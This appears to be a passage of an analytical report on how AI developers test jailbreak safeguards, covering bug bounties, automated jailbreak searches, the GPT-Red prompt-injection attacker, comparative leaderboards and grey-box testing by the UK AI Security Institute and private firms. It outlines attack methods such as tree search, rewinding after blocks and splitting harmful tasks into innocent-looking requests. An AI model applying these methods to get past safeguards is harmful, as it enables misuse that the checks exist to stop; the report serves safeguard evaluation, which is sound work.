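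According to a footnote in the paper, no contestant found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to every question from the third system, but expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is worrying for anyone who relies on a bounty, because the contestants missed a weakness that other people could find. What a company can infer from a test in which nobody finds anything depends on who was looking and how hard they tried, which a later section discusses.

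Anthropic now runs a permanent programme, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that draws out detailed information about biological threats. Accepted participants get free access to a copy of the company's latest model and its classifiers. Most of this testing covers systems already public, but Anthropic occasionally uses the programme to test classifiers before launch.

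### The Fable 5 bounties

The security company Gray Swan ran two bounties with Anthropic for Fable 5. Contestants had to complete hacking tasks instead of answering questions about weapons. They could write their own instructions for the model and use other tools, including other AI models, as long as the guarded model did the key intellectual work.

In the public bounty, contestants attacked Claude Opus 4.8, protected by safeguards similar to Fable 5's. By 5 June 2026, four days before Fable 5's release, they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes represent roughly 1,000 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Contestants found two narrow ones, both for simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses. Each needed rewording or extra tooling specific to the task.

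Only contestants in the private bounty attacked Fable 5 itself. They made 2,000 submissions, and none was a successful jailbreak. The challenge was so hard that Anthropic continued it as hourly paid work to keep contestants interested.

The 100,000 attempts are therefore only indirect evidence about Fable 5. Both models used the same classifier, but each had its own detector for suspicious activity inside the model, so the two systems could have different weaknesses. Anthropic gives no method for converting attempts into hours, but the figure works out at about 100 attempts an hour. That is close to the 114 queries an hour in the test of the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, so the order of magnitude is plausible.

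The rules also barred contestants from connecting their own programs directly to the guarded model, which prevented heavily automated attacks, and from returning to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own attack program could go back in this way, as could a real attacker who controlled the conversation through an API. Verification requirements and the contest's short duration also reduced the number of private submissions.

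The UK AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single hacking questions. That would not have won the bounty, because contestants had to get the model to complete a whole task. Someone who read only the bounty result would probably overestimate how hard it was to get any harmful answer.

### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI has run a similar series of bounties on biological and chemical risks. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (July 2025) set ten questions for ChatGPT agent, an already deployed version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks online.

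OpenAI accepted applications for its GPT-5 bounty from 25 August 2025 and began testing on 16 September. It offered $25,000 to the first contestant to get the model to answer all ten questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. OpenAI opened applications for the GPT-5.5 round on 23 April 2026. It kept the $25,000 prize but reduced the number of questions to five and accepted only jailbreaks that worked in Codex Desktop, its coding application.

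In July 2026, OpenAI turned the series into a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6 and continuing with later models (OpenAI, 2026). It doubled the prize to $50,000 for both GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July. A permanent programme can inform later releases even when it tests a model that is already public, because contestants who know the rules can start on a new model sooner.

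OpenAI does not appear to have published the outcome of any of these rounds, and it did not say in its July announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prizes. OpenAI may have doubled the reward because nobody had claimed it, or because it wanted more applicants.

People who find a jailbreak outside these rounds have fewer options. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* describes a public OpenAI programme that pays for reports of AI safety problems, such as hidden text that hijacks an agent. The programme excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI directs researchers to its private campaigns for those.

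### Secrecy

Participants in Anthropic's permanent programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without permission, they may not reveal the questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models, other participants' identities or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic may use and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely. OpenAI's agreements for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

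There are good reasons for much of this secrecy. A published jailbreak could help an attacker before the company fixes the flaw, and perhaps afterwards if a variant still works. If the questions leaked, contestants could prepare answers that satisfied the rubric without breaking the safeguards.

Secrecy about flaws that the company has already fixed is harder to defend. Security researchers often build their reputations on published findings, so a ban on publication gives them less reason to take part. The ban also makes the company the only source for its own results, so when OpenAI publishes no outcome, its contestants can't publish it either. A company could publish the number of contestants, the estimated hours and the number of universal jailbreaks without revealing how any of them worked. Anthropic did this for the February 2025 demo, and also named the winners and the general types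 of attack they had used.

### Are the prizes large enough?

Anthropic paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours of work in the demo, or roughly $15 an hour. Four winners shared all of it, and the other participants received nothing. The first bounty paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours, or about $20 an hour. That rate ranges from $13 to $29 across the confidence interval for the hours. The $95,000 includes almost $3,000 for answering the survey.

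These averages are low for skilled work, and contestants also have to consider their odds of winning. Suppose a specialist could earn $100 an hour elsewhere and expects to need 100 hours, as the finder of one universal jailbreak did. The attempt costs $10,000 in lost earnings, so a $25,000 prize makes it worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 40%. A $50,000 prize lowers that threshold to 20%.

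Offering a prize only to the first winner reduces each competitor's chance of being paid. If 50 equally skilled people compete for $25,000 and one of them is certain to win, each wins $500 on average, which pays for five hours of the specialist's time. The second person to break the system may get nothing, even for a different technique that the company needs to know about. Anthropic ran into this problem in the demo. On the third day, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It then paid a further $25,000 to the two other winners, who did not qualify under those rules. Its permanent programme avoids the problem by paying for each new universal jailbreak.

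The prizes also look small compared with what companies pay for other flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI now offers up to $172,000 for an exceptional, critical security flaw, more than three times its prize for a universal jailbreak. Someone with the skills to find both has a financial reason to look for the security flaw. Jailbreakers can also enter other contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes one with $300,000 in prize money for jailbreaking models from leading AI companies.

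Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that contestants might have found more powerful attacks with better incentives, because the first bounty paid them once their answers had half the detail of the unguarded model's. For the last two tests in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic later raised the top prize to $35,000, added a 5% bonus for each especially detailed answer and paid less for jailbreaks that worked on fewer questions. These changes give people more reason to look for the most dangerous kind of jailbreak, but they also make income less predictable, because someone who finds a nearly universal jailbreak earns less than before.

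There are arguments against simply raising the prize. If doubling it also doubles the number of equally skilled entrants, each person's expected pay stays the same. More entrants also mean more weak reports to check and more people trying to exploit the rubric. Money is not the only motive either, since people were attacking the demo in its first two days, before Anthropic had offered any. The published results also don't establish whether participants find more jailbreaks when prizes are larger. Anthropic raised its top prizes between tests of different classifiers. In the demo it added prizes without changing the classifiers, but the winners succeeded days later, when participants had also had more practice. OpenAI doubled the prize for GPT-5.5 during that round but does not appear to have published the outcome.

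Higher prizes would probably attract some specialists who now stay away, but the way a company pays may matter as much as the amount. The hourly pay that Anthropic introduced for the private Fable 5 bounty removes the risk of weeks of unpaid work and gives the company a more reliable count of the hours worked, but testers earn the same whether or not they find anything. A company could pay vetted experts for their time and add a large bonus for every distinct universal jailbreak, not just the first.

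## Automated search for jailbreaks

Companies also run programs that look for jailbreaks, such as Anthropic's rewind-attacker. A program needs no prize to keep working.

### How a search works

Most search programs repeat four steps. An attacker, usually a language model, proposes a prompt. The program sends the prompt to the target model, and a grader, usually another language model, scores the answer for harmful content. The attacker uses the score to improve the prompt. A simple search keeps revising one prompt. A tree search tries several variations at each step, drops the weakest and develops the rest. Developers can also train the attacker on the scores, so that it starts the next search with better prompts.

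Searching for universal jailbreaks takes more queries because the program has to test each candidate on many requests. Trying 1,000 candidates on 70 requests each takes 70,000 queries. Testers can reduce that number by first trying every candidate on a few requests, then running the full test only on those that work.

Programs can make far more attempts than people and can keep trying variations of an idea long after a person would have stopped. They can also run identical attacks on two models, or on one model before and after a fix, which makes the results easier to compare than those from two groups of human testers, who would differ in skill and effort.

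### OpenAI's search on GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that took more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours. A thousand A100s, Nvidia chips from 2020, would need about a month to do that much computing.

OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from the search on CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The model may run commands or programs hundreds of times during a task, and the attacker has to get past the safeguards throughout.

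| Setup | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards on, before repairs | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards on, after repairs | 0% |

This jailbreak hardly affected the model's skill, although some jailbreaks make a model worse at the task. With the safeguards on, the attacker still completed about one in eight of the tasks that were possible without them. Suppose each task took 200 steps, a single block ended it, and every step was equally likely to be blocked. The jailbreak would have got past the safeguards about 99% of the time at each step. Even a 10% success rate could be useful to a criminal who has many targets or can keep trying.

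### After the repair

The 0% result comes from rerunning an attack that the engineers had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle a new one. OpenAI says it used the jailbreaks from its search to widen the safeguards' coverage, so the repairs may also stop similar attacks. But the company expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model, and outside testers found others for GPT-5.6.

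A new search against the repaired system would be more informative. If the first search needed 10,000 GPU-hours to find a universal jailbreak and the second needed 200,000, finding one would take 20 times as much computing after the repairs. OpenAI says it aims to make jailbreaks take considerable time and effort to find, but for GPT-5.6 it published only the search's total computing, not how much the search had used when it found the best jailbreak.

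According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), previously reported hacking jailbreaks and systematic variations of known jailbreaks produced no successful attacks on a benchmark called ExploitBench. But a search for new techniques found other jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks. OpenAI added protections against these and continued testing.

One measured part of the Astra campaign used about 200,000 GPU-hours. That total covers only the model under attack, not the attackers or other helper models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI searched less than it had for GPT-5.6. Many of the attackers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies. An outsider without this information would probably need more attempts to find the same jailbreaks.

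Newer models are not always harder to jailbreak. OpenAI reported "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI responded by adjusting when both models refuse high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz considers a partial fix.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has also trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, mainly to carry out prompt injections. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. Unlike a jailbreak, which helps a user misuse a model, a prompt injection often harms the user. For example, the hidden instructions might make the user's AI assistant send private files to a stranger.

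MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* describes how OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play. The company took a language model with no hacking training and had it attack several other models, which had to defend themselves. Both sides improved over many rounds. The training used simulated settings that involved web browsing, email, calendars and code.

OpenAI then repeated a 2025 experiment in which people had attacked an early version of GPT-5, this time using GPT-Red, which was more successful than the people. More than 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on GPT-5, but fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, so the drop may overstate the model's protection against other attackers, as may Fable 5's result against Anthropic's attack program.

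GPT-Red also found a type of prompt injection that OpenAI's researchers had not seen before. Outside researchers developed a very similar attack at around the same time, for a hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025, though OpenAI says GPT-Red found it first. The company says others could not easily build an equally strong attacker, but the outside researchers' discovery suggests that people can find some of the same weaknesses without one.

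GPT-Red is poor at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation and is not yet very good at using images. In the GPT-5.6 tests, it could control only one message per attack. Human attackers have little trouble with conversational attacks, so OpenAI still uses human red-teamers and sometimes gives GPT-Red one of their attacks to vary.

OpenAI reports GPT-Red's results for GPT-5.6 under prompt injection and doesn't mention GPT-Red in its account of the 700,000-hour search. Those results are therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-Red finds universal jailbreaks. By September 2026, OpenAI was also using GPT-Red to write jailbreak prompts for testing Astra.

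The Astra results also suggest that a model can become especially good at resisting the attacker it trained against. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, the share of hidden-instruction attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenfold drop. Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks from its own contests. It estimated a 27.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol and an 8.5% chance against Astra, about a threefold drop. The tests used different scenarios and measures, but Astra's training against GPT-Red probably explains part of the difference between the two drops.

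### The same attacks on four companies' models

Companies rarely run identical attacks on their competitors' models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on competing companies' models for the research organisation FAR.AI in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer assembled by hand.

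The researchers wrote or adapted 360 harmful requests on five subjects (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats). Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed, and half were simpler and more openly harmful. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on a small sample and dropped those that did badly. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject. The table gives the results for each company's newest model in mid-July 2026.

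| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 hand-picked combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 77% of the combinations an expert picked by hand were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert had not tailored them to any particular model, so a more focused search might have found even more.

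The random and hand-picked attacks were most successful in the same subjects on the same models. This suggests a low-effort random search can find where a model is weak, but it may badly underestimate how easily an expert could break the model.

The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show that both models resist many well-known techniques that still work on their competitors. These results don't rule out rarer jailbreaks. If one in every 1,000 possible combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 37% of the time. The researchers also tested only text answers, not long tasks in which the model uses tools.

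### Adaptive attacks on Anthropic's models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including hate speech, copyright, malware and child safety. Franco, who works at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, first tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A revised version added Fable 5.1 and replaced the panel of three AI judges with a panel of five. The table uses the revised figures, which count an answer as harmful only if at least four judges agreed.

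| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated revision of one prompt (incomplete tests) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The attackers were freely available models whose refusals had been removed, and most successes came within one or two revisions. But each success was a harmful answer to a single request, not a universal jailbreak, so the results do not contradict the Leaderboard's zero for Fable 5. Many of the requests were outside the subjects that worry Anthropic most. On cybersecurity requests, tree search succeeded 11.4% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.6% against Fable 5 and 1.1% against Fable 5.1. Anthropic's finished products have protections that the tests did not include, and these would probably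 lower the rates further.

Fable 5.1 did worse overall than Fable 5, but Franco had switched to a newer attacker model between the two tests, which could account for some of the difference. Franco therefore trusts the direction of the change more than its size. Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on child-safety requests under tree search, which a stronger attacker alone would not explain.

Across tree search and persuasive rewording, Opus 4.8 gave some reply to 91.0% of attempts, compared with 56.1% for Fable 5. When Franco counted only the attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 (10.13%) and Fable 5 (9.74%). Much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search therefore came from not replying. This still denies attackers help, but Fable 5 might lose some of that protection if Anthropic made it more willing to answer.

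### Fixed attacks and familiar targets

Franco's study also shows how little a fixed list of attacks can reveal. Six fixed templates, each applied to all 7,826 requests, produced 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 17 from Fable 5. The success rates in the table understate these attacks relative to tree search, because a single tree search could send many prompts for the same request. But even if every harmful answer came from a different request, the six templates together got harmful answers to at most 1.0% of requests from Opus 4.8 and 0.2% from Fable 5, compared with 8.5% and 5.0% for tree search.

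A model can therefore do well on a fixed list but do much worse against an attacker that adapts. This limits what the Leaderboard can show, because all its attacks were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because searching separately for every model and request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

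Fixed lists can also exaggerate progress from one model to the next. OpenAI tested Astra on prompts that attack programs had written to jailbreak OpenAI's earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of the most severe biological requests in this set, while Astra refused 98.2%. Sol, the older model, was at a disadvantage because the programs had written the prompts to beat models like it. The same problem affects the 59% and 91.5% refusal rates that OpenAI announced for hacking jailbreaks.

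Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise one attacker's style, but it doesn't remove the older model's disadvantage. OpenAI's tests with adaptive attackers, which could change their approach during a conversation, are better evidence of progress. These attackers were quite different from the ones in Astra's training, and Astra resisted them better than earlier models did.

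### When the grader is wrong

All these results depend on graders, which can be wrong. Timm and colleagues checked their automated graders against 600 answers that people had labelled. The graders counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. In biology, they missed 33%. The labellers were red-teamers, not subject specialists, so some of their labels may also have been wrong.

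The missed jailbreaks matter because of the Leaderboard's 75% threshold. If a jailbreak worked on every request and the graders missed 23.6% of its successes, its measured success rate would be 76.4%, barely enough to count as universal. In biology, the measured rate would be 67%, too low to count. The problem may be smaller for jailbreaks that produce very complete answers, which are probably easier to recognise.

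Grading errors may therefore have kept some biological jailbreaks that worked well on Grok 4.5 below the threshold for counting as universal. None of the hand-picked combinations reached that threshold on Grok 4.5, while ten did on Grok 4.3. The newer model probably did improve, since the same graders assessed both.

Using several graders reduces the influence of any one of them, but the testers still have to decide how many must agree. In Franco's panel, the strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of the answers it saw and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. When one vote was enough, attacks succeeded 10.39% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 9.91% against Fable 5.1. When four votes were required, the order reversed, with rates of 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule Franco used.

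The judges also had to read whole answers, because about a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks that Franco sampled began with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, and many of these then supplied the harmful material anyway.

Small grading errors add up when an attacker gets many attempts. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model passes a scenario only if every attempt to jailbreak it fails. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a model that never gives a harmful answer will still fail about 63% of scenarios after 100 attempts each. OpenAI warns that results vary more when attackers have many attempts, and it treated the GPT-5.6 results as a rough guide. People can check the flagged answers and remove false alarms, but missed jailbreaks are harder to find because they are scattered among the far more numerous answers that the grader marked as safe.

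## Testing by invited outsiders with inside access

Companies invite outsiders into closed tests largely because outsiders try things that the staff did not. The public also has more reason to trust a result from someone who did not build the model. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI repaired the model's safeguards against the best jailbreak from its automated search, but the UK AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own tests.

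Companies often give these invited testers grey-box access, which bounty contestants usually lack.

### Who the testers are

The UK institute has its own red team, led by Xander Davies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one of the team's attacks. After a chatbot refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, the team used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts, and the chatbot eventually supplied a recipe. The journalists agreed not to name the chatbot.

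In May 2025, the institute (UK AISI) began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI describes this work as an ongoing collaboration that is not tied to any one launch. UK AISI reports that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the US Commerce Department and works with OpenAI on the security of AI agents. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the US government also took part in red teaming before the launch of Fable 5. Less is public about what the American testers found. Anthropic's account of how outsiders tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards names no US agency, though it mentions one partner without naming it.

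Companies also hire private firms. Anthropic has used Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs, ALICE and Gray Swan, while OpenAI used four firms for GPT-5.6 and did not name them in its system card. OpenAI prefers firms that have worked with it over many launches because they already know its rules and safeguards. But a firm that returns for every launch may keep to the methods it knows, and it has a reason to stay on good terms with its client.

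### What grey-box access reveals

OpenAI checks conversations with GPT-5.6 in two stages. A fast classifier flags those about biology or hacking. For flagged conversations, a second model uses reasoning to identify which category of OpenAI's rules the answer falls into, and blocks the answer if the risk is high. The customer then sees only that the answer stopped.

The four private firms could read the second model's reasoning and see the classifiers' verdicts in real time. The UK institute had the same access, plus the exact wording of the policy the second model applies. OpenAI notes that real attackers would not have the verdicts, and calls the private firms' access unprecedented.

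Each kind of information saves the tester time. The verdicts show which layer blocked an attempt and help the tester judge how close it came to succeeding, neither of which is clear from the block alone. The policy wording shows where the company draws the line between allowed and forbidden help, which an ordinary attacker would have to work out by trial and error. The monitor's reasoning can show that it misunderstood a request, so the tester knows which kind of mistake to look for again.

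On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biological cases and 80.6% of the high-risk hacking cases. A tester who can see the monitoring verdicts can work out what the roughly one in five high-risk hacking cases that it missed have in common, whereas an ordinary attacker would just see requests that happened to succeed.

Grey-box testers should therefore find a jailbreak sooner than an ordinary attacker of equal skill would. If they need six hours, the attacker might need 20 or 200. Neither OpenAI nor the institute has published a rate for converting one time into the other. Measuring it would require comparable teams to attack the same system with and without the extra access. The extra time an ordinary attacker needs doesn't protect a model indefinitely, because attackers are numerous and have no launch date to meet. They may also be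 able to use a jailbreak without the inside information that was needed to find it.

The same access makes a null result more valuable. Suppose a system has one universal jailbreak, and a team without inside access would need 200 hours on average to find it. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, that team would miss it about 61% of the time in 100 hours of work. If inside access made the search ten times faster, a team with access would miss it less than 1% of the time in the same 100 hours. Access only partly makes up for a short test, though, because the team with access would still miss the jailbreak 37% of the time if it had only 20 hours.

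### GPT-5.5: a jailbreak in six hours

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the UK institute had found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI supplied, including tasks that took several turns and used tools. Experts needed six hours to develop the jailbreak.

OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards and sent the institute a new version to check. A configuration problem in that version prevented the institute from verifying that the final safeguards worked, and OpenAI released the model without that confirmation.

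OpenAI reports that the final configuration blocked every serious hacking jailbreak it had verified from other outside testers' separate campaigns against the same safeguards. This is useful evidence about the final version, but it does not cover the institute's attack. In biology, persistent experts could get the model itself to give forbidden help. A classifier caught the most important of those jailbreaks, and the final configuration blocked all the serious ones that OpenAI had verified.

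### GPT-5.6: five weeks of testing

The four private firms had access to GPT-5.6 from 3 June 2026, about five weeks before its release on 9 July. Their main task was to find universal jailbreaks. OpenAI first checked whether a reported technique produced forbidden answers on several different examples, which takes little effort. It then tried promising techniques on the longer hacking tasks in CyberGym and ExploitBench, which show whether an attacker could use the model for substantial hacking work.

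OpenAI improved the safeguards throughout this period and says it mitigated all the firms' findings before launch. It also shared confidential scenarios about new biological threats with a few trusted outside groups, whose input led to six new test tasks. In early results, the safeguards flagged 93.5% of the key prompts that red-teamers used on those tasks.

The UK institute's results were worse for OpenAI. Some of the universal jailbreaks it found let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing attacks. The institute often needed only hours to develop these jailbreaks, and they did not appear to reduce the model's skill on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate each one, then released the model even though the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

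OpenAI did not publish how many universal jailbreaks the private firms found or how long they took. The institute may have had a stronger team or benefited from knowing the exact policy wording. The firms may also have done just as well, and OpenAI may have described their work in less detail. A reader who saw only OpenAI's statement that it had mitigated all the firms' findings would probably think the safeguards were stronger than the institute's results suggest.

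### Fable 5: narrower jailbreaks

No outside tester reported a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 before its release on 9 June 2026, but several made partial progress toward one. The table lists Anthropic's published results for tests of the cybersecurity safeguards, excluding the bounties.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
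| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting one attack, about five more on another method | One working attack on a Firefox flaw, and jailbreaks for several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| ALICE | Not published | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | 30 public jailbreaks | No compliance with single harmful requests |

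The institute and the unnamed partner both tested the final launch version of the safeguards but reached opposite results on single questions. The partner used public jailbreaks, which Anthropic could have prepared for, while the institute developed a new one. The partner called Fable 5's safeguards the most robust it had tested, which may be true, but its result mainly applies to attackers who copy known techniques.

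Trajectory Labs' Firefox attack was serious because Anthropic uses the task to measure dangerous hacking skill. The attack needed custom software and many attempts. The firm's other jailbreaks each worked on only one task. Trajectory Labs also spent about five days on a published automated method and made limited progress on longer tasks.

Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The institute's work neither confirmed nor refuted this. Its team was still modifying its attack when the model was released, and thought the changes might make the attack work on complete tasks. Quartz reports Anthropic's statement that governments and other outsiders had spent thousands of hours on red teaming without finding a universal jailbreak. The statement is consistent with the system card but omits that the institute was making progress and had not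 finished. Amazon's later report on Fable 5 counts as a discovery made after release.

The system card also accounts for only part of those hours. The outside work that Anthropic itemised for the cybersecurity safeguards comes to a little over 1,000 hours, nearly all from the public bounty on Opus 4.8. The unitemised hours may come from tests in other subjects or from government work that Anthropic did not describe.

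Fable 5 may have been much harder to break than GPT-5.6, but its testers may also have had a harder job. The people who attacked GPT-5.6 could see classifier verdicts and the monitor's reasoning, and Anthropic does not mention in its account whether Fable 5's testers could.

### Fable 5.1: what counts as a break

For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic reported results from three private firms but none from a government test of the safeguards. This is a significant gap because the UK institute had made some of the most worrying progress against Fable 5.

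10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan tested the model on tasks it had written independently, using Shade, an automated attacker trained partly on techniques from Gray Swan's own contests. In 24 scenarios involving code with a known flaw, Shade got the model to identify flaws, which Anthropic's policy allows, but not to write a working attack. Shade also tried 100 harmful queries and 100 that could serve either attackers or defenders, and got useful information from two, both in the second group.

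Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that the model had stayed within policy in all 11. In one, the model had found and patched a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had divided a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational.

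Six of those ten sessions produced no working attack. In the other four, the testers developed one with the help of a second, less capable model. Anthropic argues that the weaker model supplied the critical steps, and it expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added little. Anthropic could check this by giving the weaker model the same tasks without Fable's help, but it did not report such a test.

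The disagreement is partly about what counts as a break. The model answered no forbidden requests, but attackers used its answers to build four working attacks, all of which depended on a second model and a lot of manual work. Anthropic both wrote the policy and decided which definition of a break applied.

### Are jailbreaks taking longer to find?

The UK institute's figures suggest that universal jailbreaks became much harder to find in 2025. Davies reported that for some models, the time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. But models that anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so more capable models are not automatically harder to break.

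The figures for 2026 don't clearly continue the trend. GPT-5.5 took six hours in April, and GPT-5.6 often took hours in the summer. Fable 5 took longer, at least on complete tasks, but the institute warned that the time it spent on Fable 5 didn't measure relative robustness and couldn't be compared with its tests of other safeguards. It had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

Hours are an imperfect measure for other reasons too. Testers improve with practice, so a jailbreak could keep taking six hours even as the defences get better. If a team has become twice as fast since last year, a jailbreak that takes it six hours now would have taken it 12 hours then. Grey-box access shortens the time, and requiring complete hacking tasks instead of single answers lengthens it. To control for these effects, the institute could occasionally have the same people attack an old model and a new one with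 the same access and tasks, though they would still have more experience with the old one.

### Repair and retest

When outsiders report a jailbreak, engineers reproduce it, change the safeguards and try it again. If the jailbreak no longer works, the testers look for a way around the fix. The company also keeps the jailbreak for regression tests of later models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

The company can rerun an old attack itself, but a second attempt by the outsider who found the weakness is more valuable. That person knows which variations looked promising and can tell whether the engineers fixed the underlying fault or only blocked one example. GPT-5.5 was released without that check from the institute.

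Repeated rounds of testing can also show whether the safeguards are getting stronger. If a team needed six hours to find a jailbreak in the first round, 15 in the second and 60 in the third, they probably would be. If it needed about six hours each time, the engineers would be fixing individual weaknesses while many others remained. The institute found jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round, often within hours, which looks more like the second pattern. But OpenAI did not publish the time for each round, so the later jailbreaks may have been harder to find than the earlier ones.

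The cycle continues after release. OpenAI kept testing during GPT-5.6's limited preview and planned to run its automated search throughout deployment. This reduces how long any jailbreak the testers find keeps working, but users already have the model while the work goes on.

### When the tested version is not the released one

Every fix changes the system slightly, so if engineers keep making fixes until launch day, outside testers have little or no time with the version the public will use. Engineers could freeze the safeguards a week earlier and give testers that version, but they would then have to delay the release or leave any newly found flaws unfixed.

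Trajectory Labs developed its Firefox attack on an earlier version of Fable 5's safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch configuration. The changes to the safeguards meant the attack took considerably more resources, but they did not stop it. If the firm had only rerun the old attack, it might have reported that the problem was gone.

The firms that tested Fable 5's safeguards, like the contestants in the public bounty, worked mostly on Opus 4.8 as a stand-in. A stand-in lets testers start before the new model is ready. But the new model is more capable, so it might complete a task that a jailbroken stand-in could not.

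Late changes can introduce faults as well as remove them. Testers who receive a faulty version, as the institute did for GPT-5.5, can learn little from it about the repairs.

### Who pays, who publishes and who edits

The British government funds the UK institute, so it does not need income from AI companies, but it relies on them for early access. A company that disliked its findings could offer less time or fewer details about the next model. Anthropic describes the private firms as contracted testers, which implies that it paid them, but it has not published the fees. A firm that wants another contract has some reason to avoid embarrassing its client, but it also has a reason to find jailbreaks, because a red team that never finds anything would have trouble attracting clients.

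The company usually sets much of the test. Anthropic pointed its outside testers to example tasks that it wanted the safeguards to block, and the institute succeeded against GPT-5.5 on queries that OpenAI supplied. This makes results easier to compare and saves testers from spending days on something the company permits, but it also means the outside test relies on the company's assumptions. Gray Swan avoided this with Fable 5.1 by writing its own tasks, and the institute tested Fable 5 at its own discretion.

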